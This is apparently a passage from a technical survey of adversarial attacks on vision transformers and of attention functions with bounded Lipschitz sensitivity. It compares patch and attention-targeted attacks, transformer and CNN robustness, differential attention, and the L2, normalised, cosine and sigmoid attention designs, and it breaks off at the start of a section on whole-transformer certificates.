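*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots the attention maps of DeiT-S, the small DeiT, before and after a PGD attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps hardly differed, although an attack of this strength cut the model's accuracy from 79.5% to 11.4%. The plot averages over heads, so it could hide larger shifts in single heads. Still, if most ordinary attacks leave the attention weights nearly unchanged, an attention function that only limits how fast those weights respond to the scores would not block the main way these attacks succeed.

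A small gradient may also mean that PGD misses a weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues drew this conclusion and built an attack to test it.

### Attacks that redirect attention to a patch

The Attention-Fool attack places a patch on the image and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the attention scores between other tokens' queries and the patch's key. It optimizes these scores in all heads and layers at once, along with the ordinary loss. It uses the scores before softmax to avoid vanishing gradients.

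If the queries form one cluster and the keys another, moving one key towards the query cluster raises its score with every query, so a single key can attract them all. In a simulation with random tokens, Lovisotto and colleagues found that a smaller perturbation is enough when the query and key matrices are larger, the tokens have more entries, or the token mean is further from zero. Training also enlarges these matrices. The largest singular value of $W_QW_K^\top$ in the first layer was 0.8 at random initialisation, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

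The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner that covers exactly one token. The last two columns add momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps and improves the search without using attention. This version of the attention loss targets only the class token's query.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Ordinary loss | With attention loss | Ordinary loss, momentum | With attention loss, momentum |
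|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |

The attention loss strengthens the attack, but it isn't the main reason these models fail. Momentum alone helps the attack about as much as the attention loss alone on ViT-B, and more on both DeiT models. The attention loss brought no consistent gain when the attack had to force a particular wrong class. The singular values of the weight matrices don't predict which models are more robust either, since DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B but is more robust.

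Fu and colleagues ran a similar attack, Patch-Fool, at about the same time. It picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, lets its pixels take any values, and adds the attention the patch receives to the loss. Adding this attention term reduced DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%. Choosing the patch by attention also made little difference. With the ordinary loss, DeiT-S had 6.3% accuracy when the most attended patch was attacked and 7.4% when a random one was.

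Attention plays a larger role in attacks on object detection. DETR, a detector that passes convolutional features to a transformer, has to find every object in the scene, so a patch in one corner can hide distant objects only if its effect spreads. Lovisotto and colleagues scored detections by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100, and ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch. With a ResNet-101 backbone, a 64 × 64 patch trained with the ordinary loss reduced mAP from 54 to 32. A patch trained only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, with no loss on the detections, reduced it to 2. The attention-only patch was much weaker with a ResNet-50 backbone, where it left mAP at 30.

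They then replaced the single attacked token with its clean version and left the rest of the patched image's features alone. With the ResNet-101 backbone, mAP under the attention-only patch rose from 2 to 51, but under the ordinary patch it rose only from 32 to 33. Nearly all the damage from the attention attack therefore passed through one token. But the replacement restored that token's value as well as its key, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from redirected attention weights and how much from the harmful content in the value.

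### Attacks that scramble attention without a patch

The later paper *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) replaces the visible patch with changes of up to 8/255 anywhere in the image. These changes target the attention scores in a detector's encoder, the part of the transformer that processes the image features. The attack first runs the detector on the clean image to find which tokens lie inside detected objects. It then creates a corrupted version of those tokens' scores and uses ten steps of PGD to push the real scores towards it, with a loss that has no term for the detections.

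On the COCO validation images, this attack cut the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 0.97. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack left it about four times higher. Each of four corruptions brought it below 3: making all scores equal, reversing them, shuffling them, and moving a single peak to the least attended token. The mAP of DINO, a more recent detector, fell from 56.8 to 1.44, compared with 7.3 under the strongest earlier attack.

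DINO's result matters for the diagnosis because its encoder doesn't use dot-product attention. In its deformable attention, each token reads from a few learned positions and computes their weights from its own query, without comparing queries to keys. Repairing only the dot product would not address this case.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. Their attack targets the attention scores and can destroy detection, but it changes those scores by perturbing the features that enter the encoder, which also supply the values. Feeding the perturbed features through the clean attention weights would separate the effect of the changed scores from that of the changed values.

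Adversarial patch attacks can also succeed without an attention loss. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used patch techniques developed for convolutional networks against four base-size ViTs they had fine-tuned to recognise people. Success rates ranged from 40% to nearly 100%. All four models divide images into 16 × 16 patches, and the researchers attribute much of the difference in success rates to pretraining.

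### Comparisons with convolutional networks

A convolutional network (CNN) computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input, with weights that do not depend on the image. If attention were a special weakness, CNNs should be more robust than transformers of similar size. Published comparisons point both ways, and Fu and colleagues found both answers within one pair of pretrained models, DeiT-S and ResNet-50:

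| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Every colour value, by up to 0.001 | 53.7 | 35.0 |
| One 16 × 16 patch, by up to 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One 16 × 16 patch, by up to 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| One 16 × 16 patch, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6 | 0.2 |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 to weak or scattered changes, but less robust to strong changes packed into one patch. The attacks in the last two rows change almost the same number of pixels, but concentrating them gives the attacker full control of one token, which every other token can attend to directly. In a CNN, a local change has to spread through many layers before it reaches distant parts of the image.

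When Lovisotto and colleagues moved their patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49% to 31%, while the transformers' accuracy changed little. Most of the transformers still did worse than ResNet-50.

Model size can hide or exaggerate the robustness gap between transformers and convolutional networks. Under an attack that used the ordinary loss and could change one patch without limit, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152, so the large deficit seen in the smaller DeiT-S had almost disappeared. Some early comparisons were between ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, and ViT-B, which has 86 million.

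Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, removed that imbalance and then looked at training. They chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50, trained each for 100 epochs, and got clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, both fell to zero. They then trained both adversarially:

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
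|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-50, usual ReLU activation | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50, GELU activation | 67.4 | 35.5 |

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which puts a kink in the function at that point, while GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a smooth version of it. Replacing ReLU with GELU closed a nine-point gap without adding any attention. Bai and colleagues also found that training DeiT-S with the optimiser and light augmentation customary for CNNs lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as the ReLU ResNet's.

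Training also explained their patch results. Against an attack that pastes up to four optimised texture patches over at most 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered images, including some in which a piece of one photograph covers part of another (CutMix). ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with CutMix and random distortions. This makes the patch result of Fu and colleagues harder to attribute to unfair training, because training on heavily altered images would probably have helped their ResNets as well.

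*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (Chen, 2024) argues that attention models are inherently smoother than convolutional ones. Its measure, TopoLip, summarises the shape of the data cloud at each layer and records the largest relative change in the distance between successive summaries. On CIFAR-10, three ViTs scored 0.82 to 1.15 and three ResNets scored 1.45 to 2.29. The supporting theory assumes random Gaussian weights. It also compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger true constant.

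Chen's experiments don't settle the matter either, since they tested the models on noise, blur and similar corruptions, not attacks. The largest ViT had the lowest TopoLip of the six models, yet it lost 45 to 51 points of accuracy under each of five corruptions, and on four of them it lost more than any ResNet. Two attention-only networks looked very stable, but their accuracies on uncorrupted images were 34% and 12%, and guessing gives 10%.

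Newer and larger comparisons still give conflicting results. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained models of 5 to 90 million parameters, fine-tuned adversarially on six small datasets, with 7,200 robustness measurements. CNNs with supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best. ViTs performed better in *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own benchmark of adversarially trained ImageNet models. Both results can hold because fine-tuning on little data and adversarial training on all of ImageNet are different tasks.

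Some comparisons still use different training recipes for different models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates two CNNs and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255, but its ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation than the other three. The comparisons therefore do not support the idea that attention makes transformers generally easier to fool than CNNs. They do support the narrower claim that transformers are more vulnerable to strong changes concentrated in one token, at least in smaller models without adversarial training.

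### Differential attention

Comparing whole architectures changes many things besides attention. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to isolating it by replacing standard attention with differential attention in otherwise similar models. Differential attention computes two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

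$$\mathrm{output}=(A_1-\lambda A_2)V .$$

The idea comes from noise-cancelling headphones. Subtracting the second attention map from the first should cancel the irrelevant attention they share. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the second map to subtract. It usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training.

Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input, each arranged as one long vector, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. The gradient of the difference is $g_1-\lambda g_2$, and expanding its squared length gives

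$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta .$$

If the two gradients have equal length, the difference is $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\cos\theta}$ times as sensitive as the first map alone. With $\lambda=0.8$, this factor is 0.2 when the gradients point the same way, 1.28 when they are at right angles, and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. Subtraction reduces sensitivity only if the angle is below about 66 degrees ($\cos\theta > 0.4$). A perturbation that moves both maps alike cancels, but an attacker can look for one that raises a weight in the first map and lowers it in the second.

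The formula does not determine which case occurs in practice. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposing gradients, because the subtraction sharpens attention most when the first map gives a relevant region a high weight and the second gives it a low one. They found that the gradients mostly opposed each other in single-layer models trained on CIFAR images. In DiffCLIP, a version of the image–text model CLIP with differential attention, the gradients opposed each other most often in the first layer.

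They measured robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that change the model's prediction. For a single-layer differential model on CIFAR-10, with PGD limited to 1/255, the rate depended strongly on the starting value of $\lambda$:

| Starting $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 41 | 68 | 85 | 75 | 50 | 42 |

The rise up to $\lambda = 0.8$ fits the formula for opposing gradients, but the fall beyond it doesn't, because the formula's factor of $1+\lambda$ keeps growing. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the stronger subtraction cancels too much. Training may also change the maps and $\lambda$ itself, which the formula treats as fixed.

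Single-layer differential models were easier to attack than standard ones in all of their CIFAR tests, with both pixel-limited perturbations and patches. With four layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gap was modest:

| Attack success on Tiny ImageNet (%) | Differential | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.5/255 | 23.6 | 18.7 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 28.2 | 23.1 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 38.7 | 38.6 |
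| PGD, 4/255 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 8 × 8 patch | 64.7 | 61.4 |

DiffCLIP was consistently easier to attack than CLIP on COCO images, but on ImageNet the two were close.

Takahashi and colleagues also estimated local Lipschitz constants by adding random noise of up to 8/255 and recording the largest ratio of change in the attention map to change in the input. The differential models had the higher estimates in both the ViT and CLIP comparisons, and these peaked in layers where $\lambda$ was large. Because the noise was random, the estimates are lower bounds and may understate the sensitivity of both designs.

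Takahashi and colleagues trained differential and standard models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 1/255, the differential models were less robust than the standard ones at first, with attacks succeeding most often at depths 1 and 2. Attacks succeeded less often as layers were added, until the differential models were the more robust design. At 4/255, attacks on both designs nearly always succeeded.

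Their explanation is that each layer cancels some of the noise that the previous one let through. They assume that a differential layer multiplies a perturbation by at most $\alpha L_{\mathrm{diff}}$, where $\alpha<1$ represents the cancellation, and a standard layer by at most $L_{\mathrm{std}}$. From this they infer a depth $D$ at which the bounds $(\alpha L_{\mathrm{diff}})^D$ and $L_{\mathrm{std}}^D$ cross. But if the factors are constant, the bounds can't cross at any positive depth, because the design with the smaller bound at one layer has the smaller bound at every depth. A crossover needs factors that change with depth, and they don't say how the factors would change. In the differential models, the average Lipschitz estimate per layer rose with depth, even as attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often.

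## Attention functions with bounded sensitivity

Differential attention changes the attention function without limiting its slope. Other designs are meant to limit the slope by scoring tokens by distance, rescaling the scores, normalising the queries and keys, or dropping softmax. A quick first test of each design uses the three tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, with all weight matrices equal to 1. Under dot-product attention, the slope of the first token's output with respect to that token is 67 at $s=10$ and 6,667 at $s=100$.

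### L2 attention

In the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues, the score is

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

while softmax and the averaging of values stay the same. Expanding the square gives $2q_i\cdot k_j-\|q_i\|^2-\|k_j\|^2$. The term $\|q_i\|^2$ is the same for every $j$, so softmax ignores it. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys.

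Scoring by L2 distance doesn't bound attention's sensitivity by itself. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when $W_Q\neq W_K$ and $W_K$ has full rank. For example, suppose that $W_Q=1$ and $W_K=2$, and that the tokens are 10 and 0. The first token's query is 10 and the two keys are 20 and 0, so both keys are at a distance of 10 from the query and each gets half the weight. The first token's output is 5. Moving the second token from 0 to 0.01 moves its key to 0.02 and raises its score by about 0.4, which lowers the first token's output to about 4.02. The output moves 98 times as far as the second token, and this factor grows with the square of the first token's size.

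They therefore tie the two matrices, setting $W_Q=W_K$. Each token's query then equals its own key, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible. Two distant tokens can still get equal scores, but the token gives more weight to itself than to either of them.

The proof also requires changing each head to multiply its output by $A=W_QW_Q^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ before applying the value matrix. Queries have fewer dimensions than tokens, so a head's query matrix ignores some directions of the token vectors. Tokens can be arbitrarily far apart in those directions without affecting the scores, and multiplying by $A$ removes those directions from the output.

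In the three-token example, the slope at the first token is now its own weight plus twice the variance of the tokens under its weights:

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac{1+4s^2e^{-s^2}}{1+2e^{-s^2}} .$$

The slope is 1/3 at $s=0$, peaks at about 1.65 near $s=1.35$, and falls back towards 1 as $s$ grows. At $s=10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output by 0.01, compared with 0.67 under dot-product attention. Spreading the tokens out no longer helps an attacker, because a token's weight falls exponentially with its squared distance, while its contribution to the variance grows only linearly with that squared distance.

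More tokens do raise the limit, because many distant tokens can together outweigh the token itself. If half of the other tokens sit at $s$ and half at $-s$, the largest possible slope is about 5.6 with 101 tokens and 9.0 with 1,001. The general argument takes the average squared distance from a token to all the others, weighted by attention and measured in the units of the score. Kim and colleagues show that this average never exceeds the number $c$ that solves

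$$c\,e^{c+1}=N-1 .$$

For 196 tokens $c$ is about 3.1, and for three or more tokens it is always below $\log N$. For a layer with several heads $h$ and output matrix $W_O$, this leads to

$$L\le\sqrt{\frac{N}{d_k}}\,(4c+1)\,\sqrt{\sum_h\|W_{Q,h}\|^4\|W_{V,h}\|^2}\;\|W_O\| ,$$

which grows like $\sqrt N\log N$. (Kim and colleagues print the exponent of $\|W_{Q,h}\|$ as 2, but it has to be 4, because the factor $A$ contains $W_Q$ twice and the root covers squared norms.) With keys of length 64, the factor in front of the matrix norms is about 24 for 196 tokens and about 1,400 for 100,000.

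If both changes are measured by their largest single entry, as under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the bound grows only like $\log N$. However, the matrix norms in that version are largest row sums of absolute values, which can be much larger than spectral norms. To test whether sensitivity itself grows logarithmically, Kim and colleagues took a single head whose tokens were single numbers and searched for the inputs with the steepest slopes, using 50 random starts and sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens. The steepest slopes they found grew at about the same rate as the bound but stayed some way below it.

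Both bounds are finite for fixed weights, but they grow with the size of $W_Q$, which nothing in the layer limits during training. The bounds also cover the value route, where L2 attention changes less. Tying the matrices does help there, because a token's attention weight on another token cannot exceed its weight on itself. An adversarial patch can therefore receive at most half of any other token's attention, far less than the patches of Lovisotto and colleagues relied on. The patch's value still enters the average with a weight of up to one half.

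### Experiments with L2 attention

Kim and colleagues wanted an invertible layer. A residual block returns $x+f(x)$, and repeated substitution recovers $x$ from this output whenever $f$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1. They compared dot-product and L2 attention on sequences of 64 tokens in which one token was zero and the others were random, because dot-product attention is very sensitive to small changes in such inputs. With random weights and eight heads, the inversion failed for dot-product attention but worked for L2 attention once they had scaled the layer down enough. In a related test with trained layers, the outputs of L2 attention spread about as widely as the inputs, while those of dot-product attention spread much more widely.

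The main experiment measured what the restriction does to a language model. The models predicted text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English, one character at a time, and all used a fixed learning rate. The contractive version divides each L2 layer by its upper bound, which guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The numbers are test losses (negative log-likelihood), so lower is better:

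| Layers | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.021 | **1.017** | 1.025 | – | – | – |
| L2, tied | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.024 | 1.019 | **1.008** | 1.027 | 1.034 |
| L2, contractive | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.079 | 1.072 | 1.060 | **1.029** | 1.031 |

The dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers. Tied L2 attention did slightly better at its best depth, 12 layers, and the contractive version came close with 16. At equal depths up to 12 layers, the contractive version was clearly worse because it divides by a bound that is probably too large. In a separate comparison with a tuned learning-rate schedule and up to five layers, untied L2 attention matched dot-product attention, and tying the matrices made the loss slightly worse. Giving the tied model more parameters didn't remove the difference.

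A fixed learning rate puts dot-product attention at an unusual disadvantage, since practitioners normally raise the rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it later. The results support the claims that L2 attention trains more stably with a fixed rate and can model text about as well as dot-product attention. Kim and colleagues ran no adversarial attack, so the results aren't direct evidence about robustness.

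### Dividing the scores by the size of the input

L2 attention limits the slope without limiting the scores, which can be arbitrarily negative. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the dot product and divide it by a number that grows with the input. In a transformer their method, LipschitzNorm, uses the scores

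$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\max\{uv,\,uw,\,vw\}},$$

where $u$ is the square root of the sum of all squared query lengths, $v$ is the length of the longest key and $w$ the length of the longest value. Every score then lies between −1 and 1.

Small scores alone would not give a finite constant, because the change in the weights still multiplies values of any size. The proof therefore uses three conditions. The scores must stay within a limit $\alpha$. The slope of the undivided scores, multiplied by the size of the input, must be at most $\alpha$ times the divisor. And the divisor must not itself change too fast, since a perturbation of the longest key rescales the scores of every token at once. Under these conditions, attention from $n$ inputs to $m$ outputs has a Lipschitz constant of at most

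$$e^{\alpha}\sqrt{m/n}+\alpha\sqrt8 .$$

For a transformer, Dasoulas and colleagues obtain $\alpha=\sqrt3$ and $m=n$, so the constant is at most about 10.6. This bound applies to changes in the queries, keys and values; a change in the tokens first passes through the weight matrices that produce these vectors. In the three-token example, the slope is 0.8 for every value of $s$.

Unlike the bound for L2 attention, this one doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The first term limits the value route. With scores between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times another in the same row, so among 196 tokens, a token can give at most 3.7% of its attention to any single one.

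This cap matters less in the graph attention networks that Dasoulas and colleagues studied, where each node attends only to its neighbours. With four neighbours, a single one can still receive 71% of the attention. Dasoulas and colleagues used a simpler divisor, the size of the learned query matrix times the length of the longest input.

The researchers were concerned with network depth. When they trained an ordinary 20-layer graph attention network on Cora, a citation network whose nodes are papers to classify by topic, the gradients of the attention weights grew to the order of $10^8$. LipschitzNorm kept them stable. It raised accuracy on Cora from 38.2% to 79.4% with 15 layers and from 29.5% to 69.3% with 30. An ordinary two-layer network reaches 82.3% on the same data, so the normalisation mostly recovered accuracy lost by adding layers. Depth was useful when the researchers deleted the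 features of all unlabelled nodes, which forces information to travel further. On PubMed, a larger citation network, the best normalised model then had 15 layers and reached 73.3%, while the best ordinary model had four layers and reached 63.1%.

These experiments concern gradients with respect to the model's parameters during training. A low Lipschitz constant also limits gradients with respect to the input, but Dasoulas and colleagues did not measure accuracy on perturbed inputs.

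### Scaled cosine attention

The redesigned vision transformer of *LipsFormer* gives every query, key and value a length of nearly 1. For a query,

$$\hat q_i=\frac{x_iW_Q}{\sqrt{\|x_iW_Q\|^2+\epsilon}},$$

and the same formula with $W_K$ and $W_V$ gives $\hat k_i$ and $\hat v_i$. (Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the normalisation, not the size of an attack.) The score is $\tau\,\hat q_i\cdot\hat k_j$, which is $\tau$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. A second number, $\nu$, multiplies the output. Both can be fixed or learned. The ImageNet models used $\tau=12$, so scores could range from −12 to 12, which leaves room for very sharp attention.

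After the normalisation, token size has no further influence. The scores and values are bounded, so the rest of the layer has a limited slope. The normalisation itself is steepest for a query, key or value of zero, where it amplifies a change by $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. All three terms of the paper's bound contain this factor:

$$L\le\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(N(N-1)\,\tau\|W_K\|+(N-1)\,\tau\|W_Q\|+N\|W_V\|\Big).$$

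With $\epsilon=0$, both the bound and the true constant are infinite. With a small $\epsilon$, the layer can be steeper than the dot-product layer it replaces. For the earlier tokens 0, 10 and −10, with $\nu=1$, $\tau=12$ and an illustrative $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the slope at the first token is about 8,333, compared with 67 for dot-product attention. Moving that token from 0 to 0.01 changes its normalised query from 0 to 0.995 and its output from 0 to nearly 1. The damage to a single output is limited because no output can be longer than $\nu$, but here a perturbation of 0.01 is enough to bring the output close to that limit.

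*LipsFormer* rejects layer normalisation because of this same weakness. It uses CenterNorm instead, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries without dividing by their spread, but its attention layer still divides vectors by their length. This division is harmless when the length is far from zero. For a query of length 8, it shrinks small changes by a factor of about 8. Trained queries may rarely come close to zero, but an attacker can search for inputs that bring them there.

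The factor $N(N-1)$ is less of a concern, since it comes from adding up the norms of the Jacobian's blocks. Applying the three-term Jacobian of dot-product attention to queries, keys and values of length at most 1 gives a bound that grows only like $\sqrt N$. For any fixed number of tokens, scaled cosine attention is globally Lipschitz, provided that $\epsilon$ is positive and the weight matrices are bounded. Luo and colleagues conclude that it is not, because the bound depends on $N$, but they don't conclude the same about L2 attention, whose bound also grows with $N$.

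One experiment in the paper compares three attention functions in the same small LipsFormer, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs without warm-up. Training diverged with dot-product attention, while L2 attention reached 81.3% accuracy and scaled cosine attention 81.6%. But this network has no layer normalisation, so nothing limits the size of the tokens that enter the dot product, and the failure is weak evidence about dot-product attention in an ordinary transformer. CSwin-T, the ordinary model that this LipsFormer is based on, reaches 82.7% with its usual training.

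After 300 epochs, the LipsFormer version reached 83.5% accuracy. The redesign also adds convolutions, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the shorter runs, so the gain can't be attributed to the attention function alone. Like the experiments on graph networks, these measure accuracy on unperturbed data and the stability of training. The Lipschitz guarantee for the whole network applies only at the start of training, unless the parameters are constrained afterwards.

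### Dividing scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$

A smaller change alters only the scaling of the scores. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu et al., 2024) divides the dot product by the key dimension $d_k$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d_k}$. The usual scaling suits queries and keys with independent random entries, but after training, a query and a key may point in the same direction. If both have 64 entries of typical size 1, their dot product is then 64, which gives a score of 8 under the usual scaling and 1 under the new one.

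Large and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens. They prove that if no query, key or value has an RMS above 1, the output changes by no more than the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values. They multiply the output by 1/3 to give the complete layer a sensitivity of 1, because the queries, keys and values each contribute up to 1.

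They add that no such bound is possible with $\sqrt{d_k}$. For example, a query of zero might attend to two keys that point in opposite directions, each with an RMS of 1, with values equal to the keys. If the query then moves slightly along one of the keys, the output moves $\sqrt{d_k}$ times as far as the query under the usual scaling, or 8 times for 64 entries, and the same distance as the query under the new one. Under the same conditions, the sensitivity of the usual scaling still has a finite limit, but that limit grows with the width of the head.

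This bound also doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but for a different reason than in LipschitzNorm. Large and colleagues compare the largest change in any token before the layer with the largest change in any token after it. If changing one token's value moves 196 outputs by the same amount, the output change equals the input change under this measure but is 14 times as large under the Euclidean measure.

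The bound requires queries, keys and values of limited size. Without that limit, attention with the new scaling has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the theorem of Kim and colleagues holds for any non-zero weight matrices. In the scalar example $d_k$ is 1, so the new scaling changes nothing. Layer normalisation keeps the tokens at an RMS of about 1, but training can enlarge the query and key matrices by a combined factor of $\sqrt{d_k}$ and restore the old scores exactly. Large and colleagues propose a training method that limits the size of each weight update, which slows this growth but does not rule it out.

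They wanted a learning rate tuned on a small network to remain the best for a larger network, and were not aiming for robustness. They showed that the learning rate carried over in small GPT models of varying width and depth, with sequences of 128 tokens. Those tests cover the whole training method, so they don't isolate the effect of the new scaling.

### Sigmoid attention

The remaining design removes the softmax. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, compute each weight from its own score alone:

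$$y_i=\sum_j\sigma(s_{ij}+b)\,v_j,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},\qquad b=-\log N .$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 but don't have to sum to 1, so raising one token's score no longer takes weight from the others. The offset $b$ keeps their sum reasonable by making each weight $1/(N+1)$ at a score of 0.

Ramapuram and colleagues bound the Jacobian by

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\Big(\sigma_\infty+2\sigma'_\infty\,\|A\|\,\frac1N\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big),$$

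where $\sigma_\infty$ is $N$ times the largest weight and $\sigma'_\infty$ is $N$ times the steepest slope of the sigmoid at any of the scores. The bound contains the average squared length of the tokens, where earlier bounds for softmax attention contain the largest. If one token has length 10 and 99 others have length 1, the average is about 2 and the largest is 100.

They contrast this bound, which they describe as growing with the square of the token length $R$, with sequences on which the slope of softmax attention grows exponentially in $R^2$. This comparison overstates the advantage of sigmoid attention, because the bounds of Castin and colleagues and of Yudin and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of tokens, the slope of softmax attention also grows no faster than $R^2$. The exponential examples require the number of tokens to grow exponentially too.

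The factors $\sigma_\infty$ and $\sigma'_\infty$ aren't constants either. They stay near 1 only while all scores are close to 0 or below. If one of 196 tokens gets a score of $\log196$, or about 5.3, its weight is 1/2 and $\sigma'_\infty$ is 49. In the worst case, every weight is close to 1 and each output is nearly the sum of all 196 values. Shifting every token by 0.01 in the same direction then shifts every output by about 1.96. Softmax attention can't amplify a shift in the values this way, because its weights sum to one.

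Sigmoid attention also has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, the slope at the first token is $0.25+0.375s^2$, which is about 38 at $s=10$ and 3,750 at $s=100$. This is a little over half the slope of softmax attention, and both grow quadratically in $s$. Ramapuram and colleagues point out that their theorem describes the worst case, not the slope on typical inputs, which is probably much lower for both functions.

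In experiments on images, speech and language, sigmoid attention matched the accuracy of softmax attention. Language models needed a negative offset or a suitable position encoding to do so, because the attention outputs were otherwise too large at the start of training.

*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) applies sigmoid attention to models of gene activity in single cells, and again justifies it by training stability. The paper attributes the instability of softmax attention to large scores and to weight concentrating on a few tokens. Its appendix also states that the local Lipschitz constant of "the softmax operator" grows exponentially with the largest score. This must refer to a complete attention layer, because softmax alone shrinks every small change to half its size or less.

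### Which designs have a bound, and what their experiments measured

The table gives the slope at the first of the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$ for each function. The fourth column assumes fixed weights and a fixed number of tokens.

| Attention function | Slope, $s=10$ | Slope, $s=100$ | Finite Lipschitz constant? | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 67 | 6,667 | No | – |
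| L2, tied | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Language-model loss, stable training, invertibility |
| LipschitzNorm | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | Accuracy and gradients of deep graph networks |
| Scaled cosine, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | 8,333 | 8,333 | Yes, if $\epsilon>0$ | ImageNet accuracy, training without warm-up |
| Scores divided by $d_k$ | 67 | 6,667 | Only for queries, keys and values of limited size | Transfer of learning rates |
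| Sigmoid | 38 | 3,750 | No | Accuracy and training loss on images, speech and text |

L2 attention, LipschitzNorm and scaled cosine attention are bounded attention in the strict sense. The new scaling and sigmoid attention have a finite bound only when something else limits the size of the input, which is also true of ordinary dot-product attention. There is evidence that all five train well or stably. None of the experiments in the table measures accuracy under attack, so they don't show whether any of these designs resists attacks.

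A bound on the attention function also does not imply that a model will resist attacks. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in most layers, ordinary attacks on image classifiers act mainly through the values, and replacing the score function leaves most of that effect in place. LipschitzNorm reduces it by spreading attention over many tokens, and *LipsFormer* normalises the values, which limits how far any single output can move.

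A test would have to train the same model with each function and attack it with a method suited to that function. Ordinary PGD could give misleading results. Under L2 attention with $s=10$, the first token puts practically all its weight on itself, and the gradient through its scores is zero to within rounding. That gradient doesn't show an attacker how to draw the token's attention elsewhere, even if a larger change to the other tokens would do it. The attack of Lovisotto and colleagues avoids this problem by optimising the scores before softmax, and one could adapt it to distances by moving a patch's key towards the other tokens' queries.

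## Sensitivity bounds and certificates for whole transformers

A bounded attention function limits how much one step of the computation can amplify a perturbation. A transformer chains dozens of such steps, so proving that a perturbation can't change the prediction requires a bound on the whole chain that is small compared with the margin between the logits.

### How bounds multiply with depth

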